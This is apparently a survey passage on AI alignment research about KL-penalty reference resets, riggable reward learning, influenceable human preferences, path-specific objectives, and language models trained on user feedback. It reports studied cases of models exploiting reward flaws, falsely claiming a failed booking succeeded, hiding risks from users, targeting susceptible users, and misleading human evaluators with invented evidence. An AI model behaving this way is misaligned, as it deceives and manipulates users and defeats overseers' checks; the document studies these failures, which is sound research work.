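| Rounds completed | Responses that exploit the flaw | Penalty paid in the latest round | Penalty if measured from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.123 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.003 | 4.56 |

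If the original reference stayed in place, the ideal share would remain at 2.7% however long training continued. With resets, the policy in the tenth round exploits the flaw nearly every time and incurs almost no penalty, because its reference already did so 98.8% of the time. The penalties for all ten rounds add up to only 0.49, about a ninth of the penalty for making the same change all at once. The KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so many small changes incur a much smaller total penalty than one large change.

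The same calculation applies to good behaviour. If the rare response is a correct proof instead of an exploit, resetting the reference leads the model to produce correct proofs almost every time, whereas a fixed reference limits the rate to 2.7%. A penalty that stalls training may therefore be blocking an improvement or blocking an exploit, and the training reward can't distinguish the two.

### Why resets can still help

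*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed reference can make learning extremely slow even when the reward is exactly what the developer wants. In its example, the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training first drives the probability of that response almost to zero, while the average reward keeps rising because other fairly good responses become more common. Training must then recover a response the model hardly ever produces, and the number of steps needed grows exponentially as the developer asks for results closer to the best possible.

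A penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent this. It must be weak for the policy to get close to the best reward, but a weak penalty has little effect until the best response has nearly vanished. Resets allow a strong penalty in every round, so the policy never moves far at once and keeps giving the best response often enough to learn from it. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of steps then grows only with the cube of the precision required, apart from minor factors. The proof covers simplified policies that adjust the weights on a fixed set of features. It also shows that two methods with the same ideal policy can take very different routes towards it, which the formula for that policy doesn't capture.

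The training route may matter even if the reward is flawed. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward model for training and a separate, larger "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. They evaluated each trained model by how often its summary received a higher score from the gold model than a reference summary did.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
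|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They then checked whether resets merely had the same effect as lowering β. One run used a fixed reference with β = 0.06, and another used β = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps. They calculated that the two runs would earn about the same training reward after 1,200 steps, and this was roughly true. But the gold reward was clearly higher with resets, and no value of β that they tried with a fixed reference matched it. They also tried lowering β in stages during training so that the ideal policy matched that of the reset version in every round, which helped but still fell short of the resets.

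Their explanation is that an exploit often sits on a narrow peak in the reward, where a small change to the response loses most of the score. Long training within each round tends to move the model away from narrow peaks and towards broad ones, where the reward model is more likely to be right. In one run with resets, the reward model's errors fell towards the end of each round, as this explanation predicts. However, the theory behind it assumes smoothly varying actions, which text doesn't have, and it doesn't rule out broad peaks where the reward model is wrong.

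The advantage of resets was less consistent on a second task, following general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. Resets beat a fixed reference for the smallest of three models (17.4% to 16.9%) but lost for the other two (27.1% to 27.6% and 49.2% to 52.8%). A third method, which penalises steep slopes in the reward directly and uses no reference policy, did best for all three. If that result holds more widely, developers could drop the reference policy instead of choosing between a fixed and a moving one.

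Another experiment in favour of resets comes from *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), which trained a model to reason in a new language. Performance dropped substantially when the resets and the KL penalty were removed together, so the experiment can't show how much the resets contributed.

The choice is harder for developers who train without a gold model, because the training reward rises whether the model is improving or exploiting a flaw. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes runs in which the reward kept rising while results on separate test problems fell, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma warns that refreshing the reference changes what the penalty means, and advises keeping the reference fixed and either raising β or stopping earlier if the goal is to preserve the original model's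 abilities. The book's summary of remedies still lists a refresh about every 100 steps, but its detailed advice limits this to methods designed for a moving reference.

### A fixed reference that is only an imitation

Keeping the reference fixed protects a developer only if the reference is trustworthy. The original language model predicts what people would write, so it gives some probability to things people would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a trained agent can exploit those errors.

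Training an imitator makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, but safety depends on KL(agent ‖ people), and the first can be tiny while the second is infinite. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a 1% chance. An agent that copies the imitator exactly will take that action 1% of the time and receive no penalty, even though people never take it.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that gives weight to every computable explanation of the data, with more weight on shorter ones. Data from before a new event can't rule out the explanation that people behave normally until the event and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. When a new event occurs, the agent can therefore switch to nearly maximising its reward, with a KL penalty that depends only on how long it takes to describe the event, the reward and a target score, and not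 on how carefully the people behaved. More data makes simple new events rarer, but this protection grows extremely slowly.

Real language models are not ideal imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the language model Mixtral played a student and an agent learned to play the teacher. The agent's reward was a classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth half the maximum. Mixtral was also the reference policy. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. When they had tried a constant penalty weight β, either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty or the penalty stopped it from learning.

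With a budget of 20 units, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. With a budget of 10 units, it did this only some of the time. Always doing something that the reference does with probability q uses ln(1/q) units of the budget, so 10 units would allow behaviour that the reference shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent throughout. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-unit agent's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-unit agent's in 85%.

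The agent used most of its KL budget early in the conversation. After a few silent turns, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no further KL divergence. The reference policy never changed, but its predictions depended on a conversation that the agent had helped to write. The KL penalty is similar to the stepwise baseline, which also takes the agent's past behaviour as given and defines the default from the current state onward. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total KL divergence over a conversation, because the average per word can be small in a long conversation even after the agent has derailed it.

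Their proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people would give. Any probability left over becomes a request for help. If the true model of those people is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overstates how likely they are to do something, so

KL(agent ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ people).

An agent that stays close to the cautious imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people it imitates. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, and an agent that relies on one will sometimes stop and ask instead of acting.

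### Which earlier changes still count

Reference resets and the stepwise baseline both make past changes part of the standard for later ones, but they differ in how much the agent has been penalized by then. An agent that plans a whole task under a stepwise penalty adds up the penalties for every step. If it breaks ten vases one at a time, each loss of reachable states counts once, so the total penalty is about the same as for breaking all ten together. Under reference resets, the ten small moves towards the exploit incur a total penalty of 0.49 instead of 4.56, and each round's objective leaves out the penalties from earlier rounds. The reward for exploiting the flaw still counts in full in every round.

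Neither design rewards the agent for reversing a change. The robot that opened the door doesn't recover the penalty by closing it, and a model that has drifted through several resets is penalized for returning to its original behaviour. Suppose that after ten rounds the developers discover the exploit and correct the reward, so that exploits now score 1 point lower than other responses. One more round from the latest reference lowers the share of exploits only from 99.6% to 98.8%, and it takes ten rounds to get back to 1%. If the penalty were measured from the original reference instead, a single round would lower the share to 0.4%.

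Developers can also use a moving and a fixed reference together. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that generate images. A fixed reference becomes a poor guide once the model has changed a lot, but one that follows the model too closely allows steady drift and encourages reward hacking. Zhu and colleagues therefore let one reference move and add a penalty for distance from the original model.

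The formula for the ideal policy shows what the second penalty achieves. Let β₁ be the weight on distance from the latest reference and β₀ the weight on distance from the original. Over many rounds, the policy approaches

π(y) ∝ π_original(y) exp(R(y)/β₀).

The moving reference affects how quickly training converges, but only β₀ determines the policy it converges to. In the exploit example, with β₁ = 1 and β₀ = 0.5, the share of exploits rises towards 6.9% but never exceeds it, however many resets there are. Zhu and colleagues also adjust the strength of the fixed anchor according to the reward, so the model can learn quickly at first and has less freedom later, when flaws in the reward are easier to exploit.

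## What if the goal is learned from people the agent can influence?

An agent can influence parts of its objective other than a penalty's baseline. Developers often can't write down the reward they want, so they have the agent learn it from people's answers, ratings or choices. If the agent tries to maximise that reward while still learning it, it may score higher by influencing the people than by learning from them.

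### Learning a reward or choosing one

Armstrong and colleagues separate these two cases formally. A history h is the complete record of what the agent did and observed. A learning process ρ gives P(R | h, ρ), the probability that R is the right reward function after history h. The expected reward function after h is the average of the candidates, weighted by these probabilities:

e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) R, summed over R.

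Let ξ be the agent's initial beliefs about which environment it is in. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history h′, the expected result

Σ P(h | h′, π, ξ) e(h), summed over h,

is the same for every policy π. If some policy changes it, the process is riggable.

A process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η that assigns rewards to environments μ, so that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ), summed over μ.

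Facts about the environment then settle what the right reward is, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts.

In the example of the child who adopts whatever career a parent names, being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1 because banking is easier to do well. The same rule, asking one parent, can be any of three kinds of process, depending on the child's beliefs.

| The child's beliefs | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Kind of process |
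|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and banker and doctor are equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Can change the career, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the career | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother because 10 is more than 1. The child learns nothing by asking, since it already knew both answers.

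Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function and therefore the same best behaviour. But the constructed process may use odd rewards, such as 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, so the original process may still be unsafe.

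An agent can still exploit an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays in chess, and the agent is supposed to earn a point if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it earns the point if the other colour wins. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the agent earns its point by losing, which is much easier than winning.

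### A certain loss on every candidate reward

Now suppose that asking the mother costs the child one point, whichever career is right.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Value by the banker reward | 9 | 10 |
| Value by the doctor reward | 0 | 1 |
| Career the child adopts | Banker | Doctor |
| Score the child receives | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is one point better under both rewards, but the child still asks the mother. Similarly, a person whose expectations depend on the choice turns down the free lottery ticket.

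Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and they prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it. They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its rewards would lead the agent to do it. A relabelling replaces the candidate rewards with others without changing how the agent's actions select among them.

If a process is riggable, there is a point where two actions, a and b, lead the agent to expect different rewards, R_a and R_b. The proof relabels the candidates so that each is worth exactly 1 less after a than after b. Only this difference is fixed, so R_a can be worth 1 after a and 2 after b, and R_b can be worth −1 after a and 0 after b. Taking a then leads to R_a and a score of 1, while taking b leads to R_b and a score of 0. The agent takes a, although every candidate reward is higher after b.

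The theorem implies that the structure of a riggable process offers no protection against these losses. Whether a riggable agent accepts them depends on the particular rewards. Without the one-point penalty, for example, the child gives up nothing by asking the mother.

### Letting a default policy settle the question

Armstrong and colleagues remove the agent's influence over its goal by defining the goal in terms of a counterfactual the agent can't affect. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that reward itself. If the designers instead specify the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, writing a message no longer helps, because the message is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

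The general construction starts from any learning process ρ and a default policy π₀. In each possible environment, the right reward is whatever the agent would have learned by following π₀:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h, ρ), summed over h.

The oracle scored only on erased answers is a version of this design.

The two kinds of agent can be compared in a small grid world. Collecting money earns 10 under the banker reward, and collecting a stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor reward. Each step subtracts 0.1. The default policy walks to the mother, so her answer defines the right career. The ordinary agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. If it asks neither, it treats the two careers as equally likely to be right.

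| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, at even odds | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

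In the first row, the ordinary agent knows what the mother will answer but has to make the trip for the answer to count. In the second row, it avoids both parents because asking either one would remove its 50% chance that the money is worth 10.

When the parents disagree, the designers' choice of default policy determines whose answer counts. If the default policy had walked to the father instead, "doctor" would be the right answer in the first row. Armstrong and colleagues also note that a process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to define a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and as asking. If they later find a mistake in those definitions, they can't simply correct the agent, because a process that accepted corrections would give the agent a reason to influence the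 corrections.

### People whose preferences really change

The counterfactual agent assumes there is one right reward to find. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences an AI should serve when those preferences change. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that and order a burger.

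The paper's model adds a "cognitive state" θ to the usual description of the world. This state includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change it. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ by action a depends on θ, so a person may approve of a step today and object to it tomorrow. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the ways θ could develop, compared with the AI doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

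Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which could be a definition of alignment.

| Objective | How it judges a step |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at that moment |
| Final reward | By the preferences the person ends up with |
| Myopic reward | By present preferences, ignoring all later steps |
| Initial reward | By the preferences the person started with |
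| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have had without the AI |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designers consider correct |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time reward, but only for policies that don't influence the person |
| ParetoUD | Every possible set of preferences must rate the policy at least as good as doing nothing |

Under real-time, final and myopic reward, the AI can influence the preferences used to evaluate it. Suppose an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first and rates the exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each further exposure at +100. Three exposures therefore earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 in real-time reward, and converting Bob is the best policy over any period longer than two steps. Under final reward, one step is enough, because the converted Bob also approves of his conversion.

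Myopic reward rules out such investments, but not influence that raises reward immediately. Clickbait gets more clicks today but erodes users' trust in the site later, and a myopic recommender ignores that later effect. A recommender that planned further ahead would take the lost trust into account, but it would also have a reason to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a person's long-run average reward would be higher after an irreversible change than it could ever be before, real-time reward favours making that change once the planning period is long enough.

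Initial, natural-shifts and privileged reward judge the AI by preferences that its actions can't change, but this causes other problems. If Bob is already a believer when the AI first learns his preferences, initial reward favours keeping him one, and converting him back if he changes his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant judged by his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and stay one, even though he would be unhappy and lose 10 points per step.

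The natural shifts objective avoids some of this by following the person's own development. Much like the default policy of Armstrong and colleagues, it is based on what would have happened without the AI. But without the AI, Derek would have kept his ambition and never acted on it, so an AI with this objective would also make him a poet. An agent that can't influence the standard can still change the person to meet it. Privileged reward has the same weakness, and it also requires the designers to decide which preferences are correct.

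The two remaining objectives restrict what the AI may do. Constrained real-time reward forbids all influence, good or bad, which would rule out most of what a tutor or a therapy chatbot is for. ParetoUD permits influence that every version of the person would accept. Writing EU_θ(π) for the expected total reward of policy π by the preferences θ, it requires

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ,

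and then rules out any policy that could be improved for one θ without making it worse for another. With Bob, only doing nothing passes, because the two Bobs disagree about everything else.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either allows unwanted influence or is so cautious that the AI often can't act. They show this with counterexamples in small invented cases, so they haven't proved that every other objective would fail too. But they do give a reason to doubt that another would succeed. A formula that uses only the numbers in a case must give the same answer whenever the numbers are the same, even if people judge the cases differently. For example, Bob's numbers could also describe a child who resents piano lessons at first and later loves them, and many people would want that influence even though they object to the one that leads Bob to conspiracy theories.

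The analysis also assumes that the AI knows every θ and how it changes, which makes the problem easier than it would be in practice. It measures influence relative to doing nothing, a baseline that already caused problems in the example of the car on the motorway.

### Cutting the path through the person

Designers who can't specify which preferences an AI should encourage might still be able to remove its incentive to change people's preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if a good reward for it is hard to define and deliberately changing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be an example.

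They draw the situation as a diagram of causes and effects. An agent can have an incentive to control the delicate state Z only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through Z to its reward. A path-specific objective breaks that chain in the calculation of the reward. It scores an action a as

U(a, Z₀),

where Z₀ is the course the delicate state would have taken under a default action. All other effects of a count as usual.

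In their example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path.

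The agent still responds to what actually happens, so it takes the short path if the person falls in for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident. It averaged 1.43 points. With 11 points subtracted for each push, it averaged 0.9 and the ordinary agent scored −1.

An agent with no incentive to influence something can still influence it. The path-specific objective doesn't count what happens to the person, so if a slightly faster version of the long path happened to knock the person into the river, the agent would take it. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not when someone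 fumbles with it.

In the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built, users become more interested in whatever topics they see, so the site is not stable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests, but not their loyalty to the site, as delicate, because they thought it fair to win loyalty with good service. They tried three estimates of how interests would have developed. One assumed random recommendations, another used a simple rule in which each user's interest in their favourite topic slowly grows, and the third assumed no change.

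All three slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations changed people's interests somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed the same topics more often. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried, reduced the drift at first but increased it by the end.

Real applications would be harder. No experiment can directly measure a path-specific effect over several steps, so developers would need a simulation or further assumptions. They would also have to observe people's beliefs and decide which parts of the world are delicate. And if the articles that most interest a user also radicalise them, a recommender with no incentive to influence the user's politics will still recommend those articles.

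### Training language models on people's reactions

Developers can train chatbots on user feedback, such as thumbs up or thumbs down. Users give this feedback after reading the answer, so it reflects any influence the answer had on them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a language model is trained on feedback from users it can influence. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had trained to be safe, and used other language models to simulate the users. In each round, the model talked to these users and then trained on its best- and worst-rated conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters.

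In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see that it had. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers designed this setting so that users who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. This is the closest of their settings to riggable learning, because the model raised its score by changing the experience of the person giving the score. The researchers acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

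The model also learned to single out users who would reward harmful encouragement. In a therapy setting, the researchers made only some users willing to do this and hinted at it in the users' background descriptions. Even when such users were just 2% of the total, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were the same as before training.

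Adding safety examples didn't prevent this, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

The researchers simulated these users and built in their weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, worked with real people. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long texts or write programs, using automatic rewards that imitated human judgement. They then paid 35 freelancers and 10 students to judge the outputs, with higher pay for correct judgements. The evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

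| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's judgements of answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

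The answers were hardly more correct after training. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run. The judges took no part in the training, so the models had learned what persuades people in general when time is short, rather than the habits of particular people. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether people with more time would have been misled as often.

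Tests on products show smaller effects on many more people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chatbot partly to earn the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the researchers varied the weight on predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%.

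Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The chatbot's tone also became more bubbly. When Han and colleagues over-optimized the reward, the model kept ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart when they end a conversation. The test counted hearts, so it can't show whether the chatbot changed what users wanted or only got better at eliciting hearts.

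A similar signal probably contributed to a faulty release of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update had also made other changes, so OpenAI could say only that the ratings had likely contributed.

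Competition for an audience can have the same effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. With customers, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. With voters, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. With social media users, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

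Newer evidence suggests that ordinary human feedback rewards flattery only weakly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three large datasets, and much of this difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. How researchers collect the judgements also matters. When users made invalid moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another.

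Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect after training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points. A profile can also contain the kind of hint that Williams and colleagues' model used to identify the 2% of users who were susceptible. A group that small does not show up clearly in an average over a whole dataset.
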